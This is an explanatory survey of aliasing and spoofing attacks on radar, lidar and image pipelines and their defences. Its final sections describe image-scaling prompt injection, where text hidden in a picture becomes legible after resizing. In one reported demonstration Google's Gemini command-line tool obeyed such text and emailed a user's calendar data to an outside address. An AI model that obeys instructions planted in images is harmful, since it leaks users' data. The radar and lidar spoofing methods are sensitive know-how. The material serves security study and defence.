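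In a controlled test on simulated night scenes, the program caught the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. Some error remained because the discarded exposure also contained useful detail about the dark areas.

In the test, the researchers corrupted only the longest of the three exposures combined in each picture, and they ran the program on a computer rather than inside a commercial camera. The program took about 109 milliseconds per picture, while a camera recording 30 frames a second has only about 33 milliseconds for each, though the researchers hadn't optimised the program for speed. A car leaving a tunnel could also trigger a false rejection, because the light really does change suddenly.

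Randomising the exposure timing might make it harder for pulses to hit the same exposure repeatedly, but the researchers haven't tested this. Sensors that capture bright and dark areas at the same time, including some split-pixel designs, should be less vulnerable because they leave less time for the light to change. But if the two parts of a pixel are exposed for different lengths of time, a pulse could still reach one and miss the other.

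## How radar and lidar report false distances, speeds and objects

Cameras record whatever light reaches them, whereas radar sends out radio waves, lidar sends out laser light, and both time the echo. This lets them work in the dark and measure distance directly, which a single camera can't do. But both calculate distance from when a signal arrives, so any signal that arrives at a suitable moment produces a distance, even if no object reflected it.

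### From a chirp to a list of objects

Most car radars transmit chirps, which are radio waves whose frequency rises steadily. Suppose a chirp rises from 77 to 78 GHz in 50 microseconds, or by 20 MHz every microsecond. An echo from a car 30 metres away returns after 0.2 microseconds. By then, the radar is transmitting at a frequency 4 MHz higher than the echo's.

The radar mixes the echo with the chirp it is still sending. Mixing produces a tone at the difference between the two frequencies, as it did by accident in the microphones that recorded ultrasound as speech. The frequency of this tone, called the beat frequency, gives the distance:

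R = c · f_b · T / (2B).

Here R is the distance to the object, c is the speed of light, f_b is the beat frequency, T is the duration of the chirp and B is the range of frequencies it covers. The 2 accounts for the signal travelling out and back. With a beat frequency of 4 MHz, the formula gives 30 metres.

Because of the mixing, the analogue-to-digital converter samples a signal of a few megahertz instead of 77 GHz. At 20 million samples a second, it takes 1,000 samples during each chirp. Its Nyquist frequency of 10 MHz corresponds to an object 75 metres away, and an anti-aliasing filter weakens the tones from objects farther away.

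Several objects produce several tones at once. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into the frequencies it contains, turns the 1,000 samples into a list of echo strengths at different distances. The radar can separate two objects if their distances differ by at least c/(2B), or 15 cm in this example.

A radar needs more than one chirp to measure speed. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves only half a millimetre in 50 microseconds, far too little to change the measured distance. But this shortens the round trip by 1 mm, and the radio wave is only 3.9 mm long, so the echo's phase, its position in the wave's cycle, shifts by about a quarter of a cycle. The radar sends a series of chirps, usually 50 to 1,000 (Komissarov and Wool, 2021, *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*), and a second Fourier transform measures how fast the phase changes from chirp to chirp. The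 result is a grid of echo strengths by distance and speed. Comparing the phase at several antennas adds the direction.

Most cells in the grid contain only noise. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022) describes two common ways of deciding which contain an object. Both compare a cell with its neighbours, skipping the closest ones because a strong echo spills into them. One method averages the neighbours. The other ranks them and takes a value some way up the list, so that a few strong echoes nearby don't distort the comparison. If the cell is far enough above this background value, the radar reports an object. Because the threshold rises and falls with the background, the number of false alarms stays steady, but extra noise can make the radar miss a real object.

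### When speeds wrap around

The highest speed the radar can measure unambiguously is

v_max = λ / (4T),

where λ is the wavelength and T is now the time from the start of one chirp to the start of the next. (If there is no pause between chirps, this is the same T as before.) At 77 GHz, with chirps 50 microseconds apart, the limit is about 19.5 metres per second, or 70 km/h.

Between two chirps, an object moving at speed v changes the length of the echo's round trip by 2vT, which shifts the echo's phase by 2vT/λ cycles. The radar measures where in the cycle the echo is but can't count whole cycles, so a shift of half a cycle forwards looks the same as half a cycle backwards. Setting 2vT/λ equal to one half gives the formula for the limit.

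Suppose a car approaches at 30 metres per second. Between chirps it moves 1.5 mm, so the round trip shortens by 3 mm, or 0.77 of a cycle. This produces the same phase as a shift of 0.23 of a cycle in the other direction, so the radar reports that the car is receding at about 9 metres per second.

This is aliasing, with each chirp acting as one sample. An analogue filter can't prevent it, because the radar gets only one phase measurement per chirp at each distance, with nothing in between to filter. Sending chirps 25 microseconds apart doubles the limit to 39 metres per second. But a chirp that covers 1 GHz in half the time rises in frequency twice as fast, which doubles every beat frequency, so the same converter covers only 37.5 metres. The designer could recover the range by using a narrower band of frequencies, but this would blur together objects that are close to each other.

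Racing cars exceed the limit all the time. Malvezzi, Musiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAGE*, used radars limited to 26.5 metres per second on a driverless car that reached 70. At that speed, a barrier straight ahead appears to approach at 70 − 53 = 17 metres per second, where 53 is twice the limit. In general,

true speed = measured speed + 2n · v_max,

where n is an unknown whole number. The researchers chose n with a method from weather radar. They used the car's estimated speed to predict how fast a stationary object in each direction should be approaching, then picked the n that brought the measurement closest to the prediction. If the estimate is 68 metres per second, the candidates for the barrier are 17, 70 and 123, and the method correctly picks 70.

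On a lap of the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi, the car's estimated speeds agreed closely with those from an optical sensor. The researchers didn't test the correction separately from the rest of their system, but it should work as long as the predicted speed is within 26.5 metres per second of the true speed.

That condition can fail for moving objects. Suppose the racing car is doing 70 metres per second behind another car doing 40, so the gap closes at 30. The radar measures −23, and the candidates are −23, 30 and 83. The prediction for a stationary object is 70, so the method selects 83, which would mean the other car was coming the wrong way up the track at 13 metres per second. Malvezzi and colleagues discard readings that still differ too much from the prediction. They can do this because they wanted only their own car's motion, which can be measured from stationary objects alone,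 but driving in traffic depends most on knowing the speeds of moving objects.

### Changing the time between chirps

Another remedy, which requires no assumption about what is moving, is to send one series of chirps 50 microseconds apart and another 60 microseconds apart. Earlier, a second converter with a different sampling rate separated the 7 kHz and 3 kHz tones in a similar way. For the car approaching at 30 metres per second, the two series give the following speeds, with negative numbers for receding objects.

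| Time between chirps | Speed reported (m/s) | Other speeds with the same reading (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | −8.9 | −47.9, 30.0, 68.9 |
| 60 microseconds | −2.4 | −34.9, 30.0, 62.4 |

Only 30.0 appears in both rows. The next shared value would be about 195 metres per second away, at a speed no car will reach.

With two cars at the same distance, though, each series gives two readings, and the radar can't tell from the readings which ones belong to the same car. Noise makes this worse because the radar has to accept approximate matches, which can include wrong pairings. The second series also takes time. If the radar splits a fixed number of chirps between the two series, it measures speed less finely in each.

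A radar can also vary the interval between chirps. In *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) warn that uneven timing produces high sidelobes, which are smaller false peaks on either side of an object's true speed. More elaborate processing can reduce them.

The measured distances provide a slower check. If the radar produces 20 grids a second, the car approaching at 30 metres per second gets 1.5 metres closer between grids, which is ten times the 15 cm that the radar can resolve. The shrinking distance shows that the car isn't receding. The check needs at least two grids and depends on matching echoes from the same object, so it is weakest when an object has just appeared.

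### Ghosts from other radars

The mixer processes a chirp from another car's radar as if it were an echo. If both radars' chirps rise in frequency at the same rate, the difference between their frequencies stays constant and produces a clean tone. A foreign chirp that arrives 0.4 microseconds after the radar starts its own appears as an object 60 metres away, wherever the other car really is. Engineers call such false detections ghost objects.

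When chirps climb at different rates, the difference frequency sweeps across the band during each chirp and spreads the energy over many distances. This raises the background, and with it the detection threshold, so the interference tends to hide weak echoes instead of creating a ghost.

Accidental ghosts should be rare. Graff and Humphreys (2023) point out in *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* that a car radar receives only a narrow slice of the radio band at any instant, and that the slice moves with its chirp. In the example above, a chirp from another radar has to start within about half a microsecond of the car radar's own to get through the filter.

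Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to use interference between car radars to send messages between cars, so in *RadarCom* they measured how often it occurs. They started two commercial car radars independently, with fixed settings, and found the other radar's signal in only 0.75% of 800 frames (a frame is one series of chirps). Heavy traffic contains many more radars, but their settings also vary more. The exception is cars of the same model, which Moon, Park and Kim (2020), in *BlueFMCW*, assume will all carry identical radars.

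Even a ghost that gets through usually appears to move implausibly. If two radars' clock rates differ by one part in a million, the delay between their chirps changes by a microsecond every second, which the radar registers as movement at 150 metres per second. Wei and colleagues saw this kind of drift between two radars of the same model, even though a common trigger had started them together. Software that tracks objects could reject most such ghosts as impossibly fast.

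The results were much worse when the researchers kept two radars with identical chirps synchronised. Raising the interfering radar's power a thousandfold increased the rate of false detections from 19.7% to 92.4% and the rate of missed objects from 17.1% to 35.6%. These figures are a worst case because radars in traffic have no common trigger, but an attacker would try to create these conditions.

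### Imitating an echo on purpose

An attacker's false signal has a large advantage in strength over a real echo because it travels only one way. Its strength falls with the square of distance, while an echo's falls with the fourth power. The main difficulty is timing, since an error of a microsecond moves the false object by 150 metres, and a single cycle at 77 GHz lasts 13 picoseconds.

Komissarov and Wool simulated an attacker driving in front of the victim. Their device measured and cancelled the difference between its clock and the victim radar's, then delayed its chirps to set the false distance and shifted the chirps' phase to set the false speed. In one scenario, the car in front appeared to brake as hard as it could, and the gap shrank from 60 metres to nothing in about 3.5 seconds. In the other, the car in front appeared to accelerate away while the real gap stayed the same, which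 might cause the car behind to speed up. They ran each scenario 15 times, and the victim radar's average readings matched the intended distances and speeds to within its measurement error.

Earlier attacks had falsified only the distance, or produced a false speed by moving the ghost from frame to frame. A radar could catch those by comparing the change in distance with the speed it measured separately. That check fails here because the false speed matches the change in the false distance. However, the two radios exchanged signals through cables, at 1 GHz. A cycle at that frequency lasts 77 times as long as at 77 GHz, so the experiment demonstrates the principle but doesn't show that anyone could control the phase as precisely on a road.

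Ordean and Garcia used real 77 GHz radars and sent the signals through the air, which they believe nobody had done before. Two stationary radars of the same model faced each other 4 metres apart. The attacking radar used the same chirps as the victim but received no feedback from it, and the researchers didn't try to synchronise the two. The attack still produced ghost objects, including several at once in different directions and some that moved towards the victim. The study gives the moving ghosts' speed as both 0.016 metres per second and 0.5 km/h. These figures don't agree, but both are slower than walking pace.

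The same attack could erase real objects. The attacking signal raised the background just enough to lift the detection threshold above the real echoes, without the flood of noise that a radar could easily detect. With the averaging method, every real object disappeared, and the output looked like a normal scene containing only the ghosts. The ranking method still found one real object, a metal reflector designed to return a very strong echo.

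Ordean and Garcia report that the attack worked consistently on their equipment, but they give no success rates, and neither radar was on a moving car. They also knew the victim radar's chirp settings in advance. An attacker may not need to know these, because Graff and Humphreys developed a method for working out an unknown radar's chirps and timing by listening with ordinary radar hardware. In simulation, the method could find and track the target, but they haven't tried it on a road, where both vehicles would be moving.

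### Hopping between frequencies

One defence against an attacker who has to predict the chirp is to make it unpredictable. Moon and colleagues proposed cutting each chirp into 32 short pieces and sending them in a random order. An echo's beat frequency depends on its delay and on how steeply the chirp climbs. Shuffling changes neither, so a real object produces the same tone in every piece. A chirp from another transmitter isn't shuffled in the same order, so its tone changes from piece to piece. The radar then puts the pieces back in their original order to restore the full distance resolution.

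In simulations with one to ten interfering radars, an ordinary radar's echo from a real object was typically about 2 decibels stronger than the strongest false peak. Hopping raised that margin to about 19 decibels, a fiftyfold improvement in the power ratio. The improvement was almost the same whether or not the other radars hopped too.

Hopping scatters the interfering energy without removing it, so the background rises and could still hide a weak echo. Moon and colleagues argue that this matters less than a ghost. That is reasonable if the ghost makes a car brake hard, but less so if the weak echo comes from a pedestrian.

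Aliasing can also make the hopping ineffective. If the pieces are 200 MHz apart and the converter takes 100 million samples a second, every jump is a whole multiple of the sampling rate, so the foreign tone always appears at the same false frequency. In a less extreme case, where the tone could appear at only two frequencies, the typical margin was 7 decibels lower. The simulation let the foreign signal through the anti-aliasing filter, but a real filter would block most of it.

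Pan and colleagues note that radars hopping at random will still collide in dense traffic, when the band is crowded. In their simulations, radars that learned from experience which frequencies and start times to use suffered less interference than those that chose at random. Hopping also should not stop a device that receives each piece of the signal and immediately sends it back with a small shift in frequency, because the copy contains the same hops. Ordean and Garcia mention an earlier prototype that made false targets in this way, though at 5.8 GHz.

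All of these hopping results come from simulations. Real radars would need extra hardware, and both groups that demonstrated attacks still wanted tests on real equipment.

### How lidar turns a pulse into a point

The most common kind of car lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. Light covers 30 cm in a nanosecond, and each pulse travels to the object and back, so each nanosecond of delay adds 15 cm to the distance. An echo that returns after 400 nanoseconds comes from an object 60 metres away. The lidar repeats this measurement in thousands of directions and combines the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of dots.

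The receiver's output is a waveform, a record of how much light arrived at each moment after the pulse left. Sampling it once per nanosecond would limit the lidar to steps of 15 cm, but the pulse's shape shows where the peak falls between samples. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that fits a curve through the three samples around each peak. If the samples' heights are 60, 100 and 80, the curve peaks a sixth of a nanosecond after the middle sample, which adds 2.5 cm to the distance. The chip resolves distances to 1 cm.

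After finding the peak, a lidar usually discards the rest of the waveform. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) explains that this saves storage, bandwidth and time. In the format used in the paper, one sweep records 800 moments in each of 57,600 directions, or about 46 million values, which the lidar reduces to at most one point per direction. Some lidars keep a few peaks instead of one.

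### Why a foreign pulse looks like an echo

If a light pulse of the right wavelength from another source arrives 200 nanoseconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point 30 metres away, as it would for a real echo. Someone who knows when and in which direction the lidar will fire can therefore add false shapes to the point cloud.

Such shapes can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots and driverless cars work out how far they have moved by lining up each point cloud with the one before. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) simulated a false wall in surroundings full of real buildings, where this method normally works well. A wall that stayed at a fixed distance from the lidar caused an error of at least 3 metres in the estimated position in 22.8% of trials. A wall that moved steadily towards or away from the lidar, and was shaped to pull the estimate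 in one direction, did so in 87.2%. The software accepts only small differences between consecutive clouds, and the attack worked best when the wall's movement was close to that limit.

In indoor tests with real laser pulses, the moving-wall attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on all three positioning programs. But the 100 trials for each recording were runs of the software with different random starting values, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the attack works in new places. The lidar was also a 2016 model with a predictable firing pattern.

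Newer lidars often fire at slightly random moments, originally to avoid interference from other lidars. Of the nine models listed in *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), none of the three first-generation ones randomises its timing, but most of the newer ones do. An unpredictable shift of 100 nanoseconds moves a false point by 15 metres, so a false wall breaks up into scattered points. Nagata and colleagues accept that their attack may not work well on such lidars.

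Randomised timing gives little protection against an attacker who only wants to hide something. The attacker floods the receiver with rapid pulses so that at least one arrives in every listening period. The lidar picks the strongest peak, which is nearly always from the attacker, and records a point at a meaningless distance. Nonaka and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which such flooding removed objects from the output of most of the newer lidars examined.

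Some commercial lidars give their pulses a signature by sending two pulses with a randomly chosen gap and accepting only pairs of echoes with the same gap. But a flood of foreign pulses contains many pairs, and some may match closely enough to pass. If the chosen gap is 300 nanoseconds, for example, two unrelated pulses 290 nanoseconds apart may be accepted. According to Nonaka and colleagues, an attack adapted to these signatures defeated them in a 2025 study, even at high speed and over long distances.

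### Recovering echoes from the full waveform

During a flood, the real echo still reaches the detector, but the lidar keeps a stronger peak and discards the rest. A lidar that stored the full waveform might be able to recover the real echo.

Yoshida and colleagues trained a neural network to label every moment of the waveform as background, real echo or foreign pulse. Software then deletes the foreign pulses and takes the highest remaining peak. The network also uses the fact that many lidars fire several lasers at once. An attacker's beam is wider than the whole sensor, so the same foreign pulses appear in every receiver at the same moment. Real echoes differ between receivers because each laser points at something different.

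In simulated floods added to nuScenes, a public driving dataset, only 3.4% of the points under attack were within half a metre of their true distance without any defence. The network raised this to 86.1% when five lasers fired together and 68.0% when they fired one at a time, so most of the improvement came from the waveform itself. Firing more than five lasers at once made almost no further difference. Subtracting the average of the five waveforms, a simpler remedy, reached only 38.3% because it left some foreign pulses behind and weakened the real echoes.

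The researchers also worked with a major supplier to build a lidar that outputs its full waveform, and attacked it with real laser pulses. They used the network trained on simulated data without adapting it to the new sensor. With the lidar stationary, vehicle-detection software found 91.7% of the vehicles that the attack had erased. In driving tests at up to 30.5 km/h, it found 73.2%.

The stationary result is more convincing than the driving result because the researchers also tested the detector without the attack. Its accuracy score was 67.1 out of 100 with no attack, 0 during the attack and 69.4 after recovery, so the network had undone nearly all the damage. The researchers couldn't repeat the driving tests without the attack, so some of the missing 27% may be vehicles that the detector would have missed anyway.

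Recovery is also physically impossible if a foreign pulse saturates the receiver when the real echo arrives, because the flattened waveform no longer contains the echo. The method needs a fast processor, but speed doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle. On a high-end graphics card, the network handled about 32 point clouds a second, while driving software typically needs 10 to 20. A bigger practical problem is that most lidars on sale don't give other software access to the waveform.

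### Marking pulses by their strength

Nonaka and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach, with a chip that measures only the samples around each peak. This cuts the converter's power use by 99%. The chip is also designed to reject foreign pulses before they become points.

It extends the two-pulse signature. The lidar randomly chooses both the gap between the pulses and the ratio of their strengths, for example 5 to 3, and accepts a pair of echoes only if both match. Distance and dark surfaces weaken the two pulses by the same factor, so the ratio doesn't change. A pair of pulses from another source with the right gap will usually have the wrong ratio.

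The lidar can measure the ratio of the two pulses' strengths correctly only if neither pulse saturates the receiver. A nearby road sign could reflect both so strongly that the receiver records them as equal, and the lidar would then reject a genuine echo.

In the indoor test, a pedestrian stood 40 metres from the lidar while it was flooded with foreign pulses. Without the signature, all of the measurements failed and the pedestrian vanished from the point cloud. With it, 73% succeeded and the pedestrian reappeared. Without an attack, all the measurements succeeded, whether or not the signature was used. The 73% is a share of individual distance measurements, so it isn't comparable with the similar figure for vehicles in the driving tests by Yoshida and colleagues.

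The researchers scanned the scene twice, at two laser strengths, and applied the strength test to the recordings afterwards rather than on the chip. They have yet to show the lidar varying the strength within a pair of pulses and checking the echoes as they arrive. They also tested the check only against flooding. A device that picks up the lidar's pulses and sends them back after a delay would reproduce both the gap and the ratio, and Nonaka and colleagues say stopping it would take a separate defence.

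## Shrinking images before a model sees them

Software usually shrinks a digital photograph to suit an AI model. Shrinking samples the image a second time, which can create aliases even if the camera created none.

Many image classifiers accept only one input size. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, examined nine popular models and found that all of them had a fixed input size, often 224 × 224 pixels. A 12-megapixel phone photograph contains about 240 times as many pixels. The mismatch also occurs in systems with a built-in camera. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models took images of 200 × 66 pixels, but none of the cameras NVIDIA recommended for them produced that size.

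Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, often accept a range of image sizes, and some resize a picture only if it exceeds a limit. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits notes that fixed input sizes have become less common, but that the software around a model may still shrink large images.

### Which pixels decide the result

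Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink an image, keeps some of its pixels and drops the rest. Suppose software reduces a 1,792 × 1,792 image to 224 × 224 by keeping every eighth pixel in each direction. It keeps one pixel from each block of 64, or about 1.6% of the total. Somebody could repaint the other 98.4% without changing the small image.

With one sample every 8 pixels, the Nyquist frequency is one cycle per 16 pixels, so finer patterns alias. If smooth stripes repeat every 9 pixels, each sample falls one pixel earlier in the pattern than the last, and nine samples cover a whole cycle. The stripes in the small image therefore repeat every 9 of its pixels, as if the original stripes had been 72 pixels apart.

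Other methods calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of the original pixels inside a small window. Basic bilinear scaling uses two pixels in each direction. Bicubic scaling uses four and gives the outer ones small negative weights, which keeps edges sharp. Area scaling takes a plain average of all the original pixels that the new pixel covers.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give an upper limit on the share of pixels that can affect the result:

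(σ/β)²,

where σ is the width of the window in pixels and β is the factor by which the image shrinks. The table applies this to an image that shrinks eightfold. The last column gives the contrast of the false stripes in the example above, as a share of the contrast of the real ones.

| Method | Width of window | Pixels that count | Contrast of false stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1.6% | 100% |
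| Bilinear, fixed window | 2 | 6.25% | 94% |
| Bicubic, fixed window | 4 | 25% | about 100% |
| Area | 8 | 100% | 12.5% |
| Bilinear, widened window | 16 | 100% | 1.5% |

Only area scaling and the widened bilinear method average over enough pixels to work as anti-aliasing filters. Fixed bicubic scaling uses a quarter of the pixels, but its weights preserve fine detail, including detail too fine for the small image.

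A developer can't tell from a scaling method's name which version of it the software uses. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three widely used image libraries, in versions from around 2020. For bilinear and bicubic scaling, OpenCV and TensorFlow used a window of the same width however much the image shrank, while Pillow widened it in proportion. The same photograph could therefore produce different inputs for a model depending on the library. The libraries may have changed since then.

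### A sheep to people and a wolf to the model

If only a few pixels in the large image determine the small one, changing those pixels can replace the small image without visibly altering the large one. Xiao and colleagues made a picture that looked like a sheep to people, but Baidu's image-recognition service labelled it a grey wolf with 94% confidence.

The model was correct, because the small image showed a wolf. This is a case of sensory dissonance, unlike the stop sign with stickers, because resizing without aliasing would have produced an image of a sheep.

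The researchers then hid a sheep in each of 935 pictures of other subjects. Commercial services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every picture, although the companies hadn't disclosed how they resized images. The default resizing methods in three popular machine-learning frameworks were also vulnerable.

Quiring and colleagues explained the attack as deliberate aliasing and tested whether people noticed it. They asked 36 participants what each altered image contained. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the image shrank more than fivefold. They always spotted the hidden picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, because the researchers had to change so many pixels to produce it.

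The altered images still misled the classifier in 87% of cases with Pillow's bilinear method and in all cases with its bicubic method. A wider window makes the hidden picture visible to people, but this protects a system only if somebody looks at the images.

Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said in an August 2020 press release (TU Braunschweig, 2020) that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind.

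### Text that appears in the small image

The attack has a new use against vision-language models, which can read text in a picture and may follow it as an instruction. Trail of Bits showed that a harmless-looking image could contain text that became legible only after shrinking. In one demonstration, a user gave such an image to Google's Gemini command-line tool, which then emailed the user's calendar data to an outside address. The tool was connected to another service with a setting that approved every action automatically.

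The company reports that the hidden text also worked on Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and several other products. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these products could be misled but not how reliably.

*Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) gives success rates for a method that repeatedly adjusted an image according to Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses. The summary reports 84.5%, compared with 32.1% for images that weren't adjusted in this way. The detailed results instead give 87% and 91% for two versions of the method, with 100 trials each, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The tests used only one model and 20 pictures, and the example image size is 4,368 × 4,368 pixels, which gives the method an unusually large number of pixels to adjust.

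A larger study, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect depends heavily on how much the image shrinks. The researchers generated 300 images with text hidden in textures such as foliage and woven fabric, then sent each one to four commercial models at 512 × 512 pixels and again at a smaller size. They counted an attempt as successful if the model reported the text only in the smaller image.

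| Size of small image (pixels) | Average success across four models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

The researchers chose the method's training images for their effect at 64 × 64 pixels, a size they describe as a stress test rather than a typical input. At the sizes many models use, the text rarely had the intended effect.

Agents also seldom acted on the hidden text they read. When Zhao and colleagues placed the images on web pages, an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash detected the text in about 68% of cases but took a related action in only 4% (12 of 300). An agent running on GPT-4o took a related action in 3.7% (11 of 300). The baseline images led to 7 and 5 such actions, so the difference could be due to chance.

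This hidden text seems to consist of broad patches of light and dark, so it probably isn't an alias. Fine texture conceals the patches at full size, and shrinking the image removes the texture but leaves the patches. An ideal resizer would also reproduce the text, so better resizing can't remove it. A person may be able to read such text by stepping back from the screen, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it is invisible.

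### Pairs of images that no model can tell apart

Shrinking an image can also remove details needed to answer a question about it. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) construct pairs of images with different correct answers to the same question, such as how many marks the picture contains. After resizing, the two images are identical in every bit.

The resizing software in the study stores its weights as whole numbers, so before the final rounding, every output value is a sum of pixel values multiplied by whole numbers. Shrinking also produces fewer values than it takes in. Requiring every output to stay the same therefore gives fewer equations than unknowns, so some nonzero change to the large image must satisfy them all. Because the weights are whole numbers, this change can be chosen to consist of fractions, and multiplying it by a common denominator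 turns it into whole numbers.

A twofold reduction with Pillow's bilinear method gives a small example. Along one row, each new pixel is

(a + 3b + 3c + d)/8,

where a, b, c and d are four neighbouring pixels, and the window moves two pixels at a time. Suppose somebody changes the four pixels by 1, −3, 3 and −1. The sum changes by 1 − 9 + 9 − 1 = 0. The previous window overlaps only the first two of these pixels, with weights 3 and 1, so its sum changes by 3 − 3 = 0. The next window overlaps only the last two, with weights 1 and 3, and its sum doesn't change either. The same pattern cancels exactly in Pillow's bicubic method.

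Multiplying the pattern by 20 changes pixels by up to 60 levels, which is enough to draw a visible mark. The changes still cancel out during resizing, so the smaller image contains no trace of the mark.

The pattern also has to fit the range of a pixel, and an 8-bit value can't change by more than 255. But when an image shrinks by a factor of 1.5 with the bicubic method, the smallest pattern that cancels (away from the image's edges) would have to change a pixel by more than 5 billion levels.

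Cakiroglu and colleagues applied this test to 20 combinations of model and image size, all with bicubic resizing. Seventeen allow such a pair, and all of those shrink the image by a whole-number factor (2, 3, 4 or 6). The other three shrink it by a factor of 1.5 or 2.5. Four of the 20 combinations used image sizes that the software doesn't normally use, so their results don't apply to the models as people usually run them.

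A negative verdict rules out only the patterns that the researchers' method can build, which cancel out on any picture with enough room for the change. Two particular images could still become identical when shrunk because the software rounds its results.

### Why accuracy is exactly one half

Suppose a model has to judge the statement "there are three marks", which is true of one image in the pair and false of the other. The model receives identical data both times, so it accepts the statement with the same probability, p, for both. It is right with probability p on the first image and 1 − p on the second. Its average accuracy is

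½(p + 1 − p) = ½,

whatever the value of p. The theorem holds for any model, however large, provided that nothing from the original image reaches it by another route.

A test that contains such pairs therefore has a ceiling. If a fraction κ of its pairs are identical after resizing, a model can average at most one half on those and 1 on the rest, so its accuracy can't exceed

κ/2 + (1 − κ) = 1 − κ/2.

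If one pair in ten is identical, for example, even a model that answers everything else perfectly will score no more than 95%.

The proof requires the two inputs to match exactly, because some model could in principle use a difference in even one value to tell them apart. The researchers therefore compared cryptographic fingerprints of the preprocessing software's entire output. When they tried 72 approximate patterns made by rounding fractions, about 1% of the output values differed and none of the pairs matched exactly.

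All 45 exact pairs built for three models matched, and none of the 147 controls did. One of the three models divides an image into nine tiles and adds a small version of the whole picture. For that model, the pattern had to vanish from both the tiles and the small version, and it did in all 20 attempts.

The researchers also compared the scores that two of the models use to choose their answers. The third model returned unusable scores. In all 18 pairs the two models scored, both images got identical scores. In the 18 control pairs, which received a similar pattern that doesn't cancel, the scores always differed.

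### Another look at the same data

Further processing can't separate the images in such a pair, because both give the model the same numbers. Asking the model to look again, reason for longer or vote over several attempts only reuses those numbers. When Cakiroglu and colleagues gave a model a fixed round of self-criticism on 80 pairs, its accuracy was still exactly one half.

A higher-resolution crop can help because it is sampled afresh from the original photograph. If the whole image has to shrink twofold to fit into the model, its middle half can fit without shrinking, so the marks inside it survive. In practice, a central crop improved the model's accuracy on only 13 of the 80 pairs, made no difference on 60 and lowered accuracy on 7.

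One likely reason is that the crop covered the same central area for every question. The model may also have been bad at recognising the marks. In some controls, the software didn't shrink the images, so the marks reached the model intact and its scores for the two images differed. The model still averaged between 49.75% and 50.28%. A score near one half therefore doesn't prove that resizing destroyed the information, since a model may receive it and fail to use it.

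The researchers also tried these remedies on 1,280 ordinary test items. Looking again and reasoning for longer had no measurable effect on average, and the central crop lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Choosing the best of ten crops raised it by 3.5 points, but the researchers used the correct answers to make that choice. Software that tried to judge from the shrunken image alone whether another look would help did no better than keeping the first answer.

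Cakiroglu and colleagues say they didn't measure how often ordinary photographs fail in this way, and the constructed pairs don't show it. Natural images rarely have dimensions that shrink by a whole-number factor. None of 200 benchmark images did, so the researchers resized them first. They could then build matching pairs from 48, but the marks were clearly legible in only 8. JPEG compression can also break the exact match.

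### Smoothing before shrinking

Smoothing an image with an anti-aliasing filter before shrinking it prevents most hidden pictures from appearing, with only a small drawback. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (Lohn, 2020) hid each of 1,000 photographs inside another and had a standard classifier label the results with and without the filter.

| Images | Filter | Labelled as visible picture | Labelled as hidden picture |
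|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Off | 86.9% | – |
| Unaltered | On | 85.0% | – |
| Altered | Off | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| Altered | On | 82.1% | 0.3% |

The filter lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 2 percentage points, a drop Lohn attributes to blur. It could also make resizing large images far slower. The test used photographs from ImageNet, where most pictures are only a few hundred pixels wide, so it provides little evidence about accidental aliasing in large photographs.

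Quiring and colleagues found that area scaling was also a good defence. They could still make the shrunken image show a picture they had chosen, but only by overwriting so much of the original that the change was obvious. They also designed a filter that replaces each pixel the resizer will use with the median of its neighbours. The classifier then gave the original label for at least 99.6% of the altered images, and the filter took much less time to run than the classifier.

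These defences stop an attacker from substituting a whole picture, but subtler changes can still get through. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) found that four of five defences left weaknesses when an attacker targeted the resizer and the model together.

Smoothing gave no protection against the text that Zhao and colleagues hid in textures. In a separate test with one model, the attack succeeded in 68% of cases without a defence and in 67 to 69% with area scaling or other kinds of filtering.

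It can't prevent identical pairs either, because averaging produces them. If area scaling averages two neighbouring pixels, raising one by 20 levels and lowering the other by 20 leaves the average unchanged. Cakiroglu and colleagues found patterns that cancel at every ratio for which they could reproduce this kind of averaging exactly.

### Previews, random sizes and comparisons

Trail of Bits recommends showing users the image that the model will receive. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the full-size picture instead, so users couldn't see the hidden text. A preview should reveal a substituted picture or readable text, although Trail of Bits reports no test of how often people would notice. A missing mark is harder to spot because the user has to compare the preview with the original. Previews also don't help when an agent collects images from web pages with nobody watching.

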